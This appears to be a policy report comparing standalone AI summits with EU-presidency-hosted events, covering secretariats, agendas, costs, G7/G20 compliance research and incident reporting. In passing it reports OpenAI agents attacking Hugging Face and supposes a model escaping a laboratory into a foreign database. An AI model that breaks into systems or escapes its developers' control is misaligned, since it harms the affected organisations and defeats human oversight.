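| | Hybrid: a small permanent team plus the host's staff | Some continuity, and the host keeps its influence | Needs regular funding | OECD's support for the G20 |
| | Formal: an independent permanent office | Strongest continuity; can track promises | Expensive and slow to negotiate | ASEAN, the group of South-East Asian states |
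| Who sets the agenda? | The host | Clear ownership | Subjects change with each summit | AI summits so far |
| | Parallel workstreams | More expertise and more voices | Hard to coordinate | Paris summit |
| | Three successive hosts together | Continuity over several summits | Larger countries may dominate | EU Council trio |
| | An international steering committee | Long-term direction | Members may disagree, or one interest may take over | Global Partnership on AI |

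Velasco and colleagues recommended that regions take turns and that countries within the region bid to host, with a vote two years ahead. A small permanent team would stay from one summit to the next. Summits would be annual, with a technical meeting in between to check progress on earlier promises.

They preferred the hybrid secretariat partly because of trust. An existing organisation could run a formal secretariat, but some governments might object to the organisation chosen. China, for example, is not a member of the OECD. Most international summits also grow out of an organisation that already has a founding treaty. The AI summits began without one, so governments would have to negotiate a structure for meetings they already attend.

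### Two tracks and three hosts

The most important proposal was to divide each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal only with advanced AI. A core group of governments would negotiate, with the leading AI companies taking part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would cover wider subjects, such as AI in public services. The host would choose its topics and invite a much larger group of countries.

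Membership of the core group would depend on published criteria, such as a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its concentration of experts and its regulation. Velasco and colleagues suggested the EU and 15 countries, including the United States, China, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates.

The previous, current and next hosts would form a "troika" to pass on experience and plan several summits together. The core group would set the agenda for Track 1, while each host would set the agenda for Track 2 and keep the final say over its own summit's outcomes.

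Under this arrangement, France and India could have held much the same broad summits in 2025 and 2026 while the core group continued the focused work on risk thresholds that ministers had begun in Seoul. But the core group would have needed American agreement, which was hard to get in Paris, and a host with the final say could still have left safety out of the declaration.

The proposal would also let only core group members host, which conflicts with Velasco and colleagues' wish for neutral venues that rival powers will attend. Switzerland is not on the suggested list of members, although neutrality is one of Switzerland's main qualifications. The group would have to relax either its criteria or its hosting rule to let Switzerland host.

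The plan for three hosts to work together borrows from the EU presidency trio, which Vaznonytė found does little to constrain individual presidencies. Summit hosts lack the common treaties and permanent staff that EU presidencies share, so a joint plan would probably constrain them even less unless the permanent team were set up first.

### What had changed by July 2026

In an update published on 15 July 2026, Velasco and colleagues found that the series had grown in size and participation, and that governments had announced hosts up to 2028. But they thought its continued reliance on informal arrangements, agendas set by the host and a temporary secretariat limited its long-term effect on policy. They again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. Without these, they argued, wider public engagement could displace steady work on frontier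 AI.

In their original timetable, Velasco and colleagues wanted governments to name the next three hosts and start building a secretariat within six months, and to settle membership and handover procedures within a year. After eighteen months, governments had made much progress only on naming hosts, and even then Switzerland had sixteen months' notice instead of two years.

Switzerland could start some of this work without waiting for the others. Its officials said in May that they wanted more continuity in the series and were considering how to make it more permanent. DFRLab had also urged Geneva to set up processes that would outlast a single summit. Switzerland could offer to keep a few staff after June 2027 and hand their records to the next host, and this would need little more than that host's consent.

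### Whether formal rules would weaken the summits

A host that can shape a summit around its own industry and political priorities has good reason to fund it and involve its leader. Its negotiators can then use the attention to press other governments and companies for promises. Velasco and colleagues concede that formal rules could weaken that motive, and that countries may stay away if the rules feel too restrictive. They think sustained political commitment matters more than any particular design, and that the lack of rules helped the early summits gain that commitment.

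The record only partly supports the arguments for giving hosts a free hand. All the hosts had one, and their leaders took a close interest, but Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi used that freedom to move the series away from frontier safety. Hosts who are free to set the agenda bring political interest to the subjects they prefer, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

Two tracks would let the host keep control of one part of the summit, but the host's leader would probably pay most attention to that part and leave most of the work in Track 1 to officials. Officials could compare test methods or define a serious incident, but they would be less able to make decisions that need political authority, such as giving evaluators a right of access to unreleased models.

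Another obstacle is that the series needs American participation. The US government rejects global governance of AI, and it might see a core group with membership rules and a steering committee as a form of it. A small secretariat that organises meetings and records promises would be easier for the United States to accept, which is a good reason to begin there and leave membership until later.

### The UN Global Dialogue and its scientific panel

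The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to all member states, and companies, researchers and civil society also take part. It cannot make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. They assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and report to the Dialogue without prescribing policy.

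The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Rösti announced the dates of the Swiss summit there. Speaking for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, he said AI had to be firmly anchored in human rights. The second Dialogue is due in New York in 2027.

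The scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, overlaps with the *International AI Safety Report*, which he leads. His team has narrowed the report to frontier risks, partly because the panel has a wider remit. The division is reasonable but incomplete, since the panel also examined the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Some duplication may be useful, because the panel has the authority of a UN body and the report's writers don't need any government's approval.

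Whether the Dialogue duplicates the summits depends on what the summits discuss. Velasco and colleagues saw the series as an "agile complement" to the UN. A smaller group would work on advanced AI and pass its results to a forum where every country has a seat, and the organisers would coordinate their schedules. That argument was sound for a series limited to advanced AI, but it fits the recent summits poorly. Access for developing countries was the main subject in New Delhi, and Rösti told the Dialogue that Switzerland would emphasise it in 2027 too. The UN is better placed to discuss it, because developing countries attend by right rather than at a host's invitation.

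Duplication mainly burdens governments and organisations with few staff. Latin American participants in the Global Network Initiative workshop called "summit proliferation" a governance problem in itself. Others suggested that governments and companies report on their summit promises at the Dialogue, which would give them a regular audience without creating another meeting.

The summits still have some advantages over the UN. A host can obtain promises directly from companies, as happened in Seoul and New Delhi, and can publish a declaration without every state's consent. The United States also signed the New Delhi Declaration while opposing a larger role for the UN. Switzerland could make the most of these advantages by devoting its two days to frontier developers and the governments that oversee them, and leaving the Dialogue more of the discussion about access. The summit's current theme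 allows this but does not require it.

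## Standalone summits and presidency-hosted events compared

A standalone summit is the better way to get frontier developers and their home governments to discuss a new risk. A government holding the Council presidency can do more afterwards, because it chairs the Council's talks on EU laws, but it would have that power without hosting an event. Ireland's October summit is the only large presidency-hosted AI event among the cases here, so some of its weaknesses may reflect Ireland's choices more than the format.

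| Meeting | Form | Who took part | Result | Room for critics | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Standalone | 28 countries and the EU; about 150 people | Declaration; testing plan | Little; over 100 signed a protest letter | £27.7 million (one department) |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Standalone, two hosts | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers from a larger group | Three government texts; company commitments | Some civil society on the second day | – |
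| Paris, February 2025 | Standalone, with a co-chair | More than 100 countries | Statement signed by 58 countries | About a third of places planned for civil society | – |
| Berlin, November 2025 | Mixed | EU ministers | Declaration on digital sovereignty | – | – |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Standalone | More than 20 leaders; at least 500,000 visitors | Declaration endorsed by 90 countries; company commitments | Own events, but no access on the leaders' day | 65 crore rupees |
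| Dublin, 14 October 2026 | Presidency-hosted | 1,500 delegates expected, mostly business speakers | Declaration without Italy and Spain | One union speaker | €341,000, plus undisclosed sums |
| Paris, 9 November 2026 | Standalone | About 50 people | Declaration signed by nine governments and nine companies | Some safety groups also signed | – |
| Dublin, 13 November 2026 | Called by the European Council's president | 27 EU leaders | No joint conclusions on safety | Geoffrey Hinton briefed the leaders | – |
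| Geneva, June 2027 | Standalone | Not yet known | Not yet known | Open preparatory events | 6 million francs (estimate) |

### Who attends, and who hears the critics

Governments outside Europe have more reason to attend a standalone summit. The United States and China both endorsed the declarations from Bletchley Park and New Delhi, and companies from three continents made the Seoul commitments. A presidency can mainly count on Europeans to attend its events. Ireland expected to host at least 50 European leaders during its six months, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s EU presidency set to cost State more than €293m* (2025). It could invite anyone else, and American companies featured prominently on the October programme. But the US government had little reason to attend a meeting about European competitiveness.

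Critics' access depends more on the host country than on whether the event is a standalone summit or hosted by a presidency. France planned for many more critics in 2025 than Britain had invited in 2023, while Ireland gave campaign groups no speaking slots. The host's parliament can help critics get in. Irish members of parliament challenged their minister before the Dublin summit, and the organisers added a trade unionist. In Britain, a week after the Bletchley Park summit, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Matt Clifford and Emran Mian, who had both worked on it. By then members could ask for explanations but could not change the guest list.

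Critics can influence a law negotiated by a presidency more reliably than a summit text, because the European Parliament must approve the law and MEPs can take up their demands. At a summit, campaign groups have no such ally with a vote on the text. Some of the AI Act's limits on biometric surveillance were added because MEPs took up critics' demands.

### Choosing the subject and preparing for it

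Standalone summit hosts and EU presidencies can both choose any subject for their events, but a presidency is likely to prefer a theme that the Commission and the 26 other governments already accept, because it needs their cooperation on its legislative files.

The preparations in Dublin fit that pattern. Niamh Smyth, the Irish minister for AI, took a proposal for a global AI summit to a parliamentary committee in July 2025, fifteen months before the event. At the time, IrishCentral expected the summit to focus on "ethical guardrails in AI development". By March 2026 the theme was European growth. Ireland had time to recruit speakers, but the original subject dropped off the programme during the long preparation.

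Preparation for standalone summits has taken from a few weeks to well over a year. France appointed its envoy for the February 2025 summit in March 2024, according to AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association. In 2026, France brought governments and companies together in Paris less than four months after the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. An EU presidency can also call an urgent meeting, but only if the event that prompts it happens during the presidency's six months.

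### What the meetings cost

The published spending figures cover different things. In a *Response* to a freedom-of-information request, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) put its spending on the Bletchley Park summit at £27.7 million, or about £185,000 per participant. The department did not break down the total, which excludes spending by other public bodies.

India had spent 65 crore rupees (650 million, or roughly $7 million) on the AI Impact Summit by 9 March 2026, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*. Deccan Herald's *AI Impact Summit generated Rs 69 cr in revenue* (2026) reported that India earned 69 crore from selling exhibition space and related services, so on these figures the event paid for itself. But a host that relies on exhibitors for revenue has a motive to please them.

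Ireland allocated €341,000 from its presidency budget to its October summit, according to a parliamentary answer reported by Carolan. The full cost was higher because two other state agencies contributed sums that the government did not disclose. Ireland expected its whole presidency to cost more than €293 million, including €125 million for the police. That total probably leaves out much of the staff time, since the agriculture department, for example, planned to meet its staffing needs mainly from existing resources, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *EU presidency to cost Department of Agriculture €3.3m*.

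A government that holds the EU presidency can probably add an AI event cheaply, because it already has planners and security arrangements. But EU members rarely hold the presidency, and other countries never do. A standalone summit usually needs a larger, separate budget, though any government can hold one when the subject is pressing.

### From a promise to a law

None of the meetings in the table created a legal duty. The Seoul commitments came closest, because legislators later made safety frameworks compulsory.

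A presidency-hosted event could lead to law more directly than a standalone summit, because the host could raise a subject with ministers at the event and then put it on the agenda of the Council meetings it chairs. Ireland did not do this for frontier safety. It also held its summit in mid-October, only eleven weeks before Lithuania took over, which left less time to follow up than an event in July would have.

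A law also makes follow-up depend less on goodwill, because a regulator can fine companies that ignore it. But a law is not always more reliable than a declaration, because its rules can be delayed, as the AI Act's high-risk rules were.

### How well the G7 and G20 keep their promises

The best evidence on whether governments keep non-binding summit promises comes from the G7 and the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Brazil. The G7 Research Group, a network of volunteers based at the University of Toronto, selects about 20 promises from each G7 summit and uses public sources to check what each member did about them in the following year. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The group averages the scores and converts them to percentages, so that −1 becomes 0 per cent and 0 becomes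 50 per cent.

van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, give an average of +0.61, or 80 per cent, for the 2025 summit. The four previous summits scored between 90 and 96 per cent. Among the members, the EU did best in 2025 with 95 per cent and Japan worst with 65. The G20's record is weaker. Kirton (2026), in *G20@20 Review’s Recommendations and G20 Compliance*, reports an average of 71 per cent over 447 assessments of promises made between 2008 and 2024, and 75 per cent on digital subjects.

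Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, puts average G7 compliance with AI promises at 92 per cent and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together, but the evidence is too thin to support that conclusion. The average covers only four of the 57 promises on AI that G7 leaders made from 2018 to 2024, and one of the four, to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", would have been hard to break. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 Evian summit, reports average compliance of 74 per cent across 22 assessed promises on digital subjects.

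The percentages probably overstate governments' compliance in general. According to its *Final Compliance Report on the 2024 Apulia Summit*, the G7 Research Group assessed only 20 of the 148 promises from 2025 and 20 of the 469 from 2024. It also gives half marks for work in progress. Dobson's *G7 France* found that high compliance on development consistently came from low-cost actions that leaders controlled directly.

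Compliance looks much lower in earlier research, partly because scores were converted to percentages differently. Kokotsis and Daniels (1999), in *G8 Summits and Compliance*, describe a study by von Furstenberg and Daniels of 209 economic promises that G7 leaders made from 1975 to 1989. The average score was +0.317, which the researchers took to mean that governments had delivered about a third of what they promised. The Toronto group's conversion would turn the same score into 66 per cent. Even then, the scores aren't directly comparable, because the early study mostly measured economic results, such as inflation, while the Toronto group measures what governments did. In *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?*, von Furstenberg and Daniels concluded that leaders had done better than cynics believed but much worse than they should have.

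A high score also doesn't show that the summit made any difference, since governments may promise what they already plan to do. Kirchner's *The G20 and global governance* found that countries with better policies and institutions complied more with G20 promises, but that compliance did not predict later improvements in either. Kirchner concluded that international cooperation is a symptom of domestic policy, not a cause. That is a serious challenge to summits with broad economic aims, but it applies less to a specific promise with a deadline, such as the one companies made in Seoul. Several of those companies published their first safety framework around the deadline.

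*Raising compliance with G20 commitments* found that ministerial meetings and strongly binding language had significant positive effects on compliance, even after controlling for the size and wealth of members' economies. Kirton (2026), in *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance*, reports a similar pattern for the G7's 2025 promises at the halfway stage. Compliance was 78 per cent for the 60 per cent of promises with firm verbs, such as "implement", and 35 per cent for those with weak ones, such as "continue". The real gap was probably much smaller, because these figures imply an overall average of 61 per cent, while the group had reported 75 per cent. The 35 per cent may be an unconverted score of +0.35, which would equal about 68 per cent.

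The ministry in charge also matters. Kokotsis and Daniels found that the United States and Canada did better on promises carried out by their finance ministries than on those carried out by newer environment agencies, because the finance ministries had clear responsibilities and regular contact with their foreign counterparts.

On this evidence, the AI summits are badly placed to get governments to carry out their safety promises. In the declarations, governments mostly "recognise" and "take note", and they rely on institutes that are only a few years old. In the Council, ministers and officials responsible for digital policy meet regularly whoever holds the presidency, so they can keep returning to a subject until they settle it.

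### Berlin and other mixed forms

On 18 November 2025, during Denmark's EU presidency, France and Germany held a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin. No EU procedure required the meeting, but the participants were ministers who also meet in the Council. *Ireland signs Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, reports that they signed the declaration and discussed the Digital Omnibus. The Commission published the Omnibus the next day.

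This timing gave France and Germany a chance to influence how ministers first saw the package, although it was too late to change the proposal itself. They still included Denmark, which co-hosted a side meeting with France on a minimum age for social media. Ministers from Greece, Cyprus, Spain, Slovenia and Ireland attended.

The Berlin model suits governments that don't want to wait for their turn at the presidency. Germany last held it in 2020 and France in 2022, so neither can expect it again before about 2034. Without the presidency, however, they could not schedule Council meetings or write the compromise texts, and had to rely on Denmark and then Cyprus to take their ideas further. Digital sovereignty was prominent again in Dublin eleven months after the Berlin summit, but it is hard to say how much the summit contributed, because the Commission was promoting the same idea.

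A government can also set the agenda by chairing another international body. France did this twice in 2026, as president of the G7 and then of the UN Security Council, before it gathered signatures in Paris. At the G7 summit in Evian, it scheduled a formal session between G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, describes it as the second such session with business in the G7's history, after one with internet executives in 2011. The G7 already brings leaders together every year, so France did not have to persuade them to attend a separate event. Britain will have a similar opportunity when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

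### An illustration: common reporting of AI incidents

Suppose an EU government wants countries to report serious AI incidents in the same way. This example does not describe the plans of Switzerland or Lithuania.

The EU's code of practice, California and New York set different deadlines for reporting AI incidents, and the Paris Declaration of November 2026 sets none. A country could still learn from the press that a model had escaped from a laboratory abroad and entered one of its databases.

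At Geneva, the government could seek a shared definition of a serious incident and a standard report form. It could also ask companies to promise to send the form to every affected government within a fixed number of days. Google and Meta would be the most useful companies to add, since neither signed in Paris. Participants in the Swiss consultations have already asked for standard incident reports, so the host should not be hard to persuade. The United States might accept a common form more readily than a new international body, particularly as it has already agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. But nobody could enforce the result, and the government would need to approach Switzerland months before June because Switzerland will write the draft.

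Lithuania will hold the Council presidency from January to June 2027. Without waiting for a proposal, it could put AI incidents on the agenda of a working party, discuss them at an informal meeting of ministers, and draft Council conclusions, a political text setting out the ministers' common position. EU governments could then make the same request in Geneva.

Lithuania will probably also chair the trilogues on the wider Digital Omnibus, which changes how companies report cyberattacks. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, that is both a cyberattack and an AI incident, so Lithuania could try to make the two kinds of report compatible. Negotiators set a precedent when they added a change to the machinery law to the AI package. But the other governments would have to agree to widen the Council's position. They have already turned down a single EU portal for reporting cyberattacks,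 so they would probably resist a new central system for AI as well.

**A new legal duty would need a Commission proposal.** Such a duty could be a fixed deadline in the AI Act itself, compulsory reporting for models below the systemic-risk threshold, or a requirement to pass reports to governments outside the EU. The Council can request a proposal by simple majority, but the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons. Lithuania's presidency would also be too short to complete the law. Even the recent amendments to the AI Act, which had a pressing deadline, took longer than one presidency.

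The government could join the two routes like this:

1. From January to March, Lithuania schedules talks among EU officials, who draft a definition and a form based on existing EU rules.
2. In April and May, ministers adopt conclusions supporting the draft, and the EU offers it to Switzerland during the preparations for Geneva.
3. On 21 and 22 June, governments endorse the form and companies promise to use it from a fixed date.
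4. From July, Greece takes over the presidency and leads the Council's request for a Commission proposal. Countries outside the EU can put the same form into their own rules.

The timetable is tight because the Geneva summit ends eight days before Lithuania's term does, so Greece would have to take part from the start. The EU would also need to accept changes to its draft, or other governments might see Geneva as a way to export European regulation. Even if Geneva failed, the EU could still improve its own reporting, and even if the Commission refused to propose a law, the companies' promises would still be public.

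### When each form works best

The strongest case for a standalone summit is that a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable models, and their home governments don't belong to any body that an EU presidency chairs. Velasco and colleagues point out that the G7, the OECD and the United Nations discuss AI in general, but none is dedicated to the most advanced systems. They also credit the early summits with strengthening safety teams inside AI companies, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

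This case holds only if the host wants to discuss frontier safety, since guests cannot put it on the programme. The leading developers, and preferably their governments, also have to take part, and the promises need a deadline and somebody to check them. Seoul met most of these conditions, and private groups did the checking. The Paris summit of 2025 and the New Delhi summit did not meet the first, despite having far more signatories.

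The strongest case for a presidency-hosted event is that the host can raise its results in the Council the following week. Companies that want to sell in the EU must follow any resulting law, whether or not they attended the event and whatever their own governments think of global rules.

For that to work, the Commission must already have made a suitable proposal or be willing to make one. The event must come early in the term and cover the same subject as the proposal. The other governments must also trust the host, which is harder if its guests are mostly companies with an interest in the law. Ireland's summit met few of these conditions for frontier safety.
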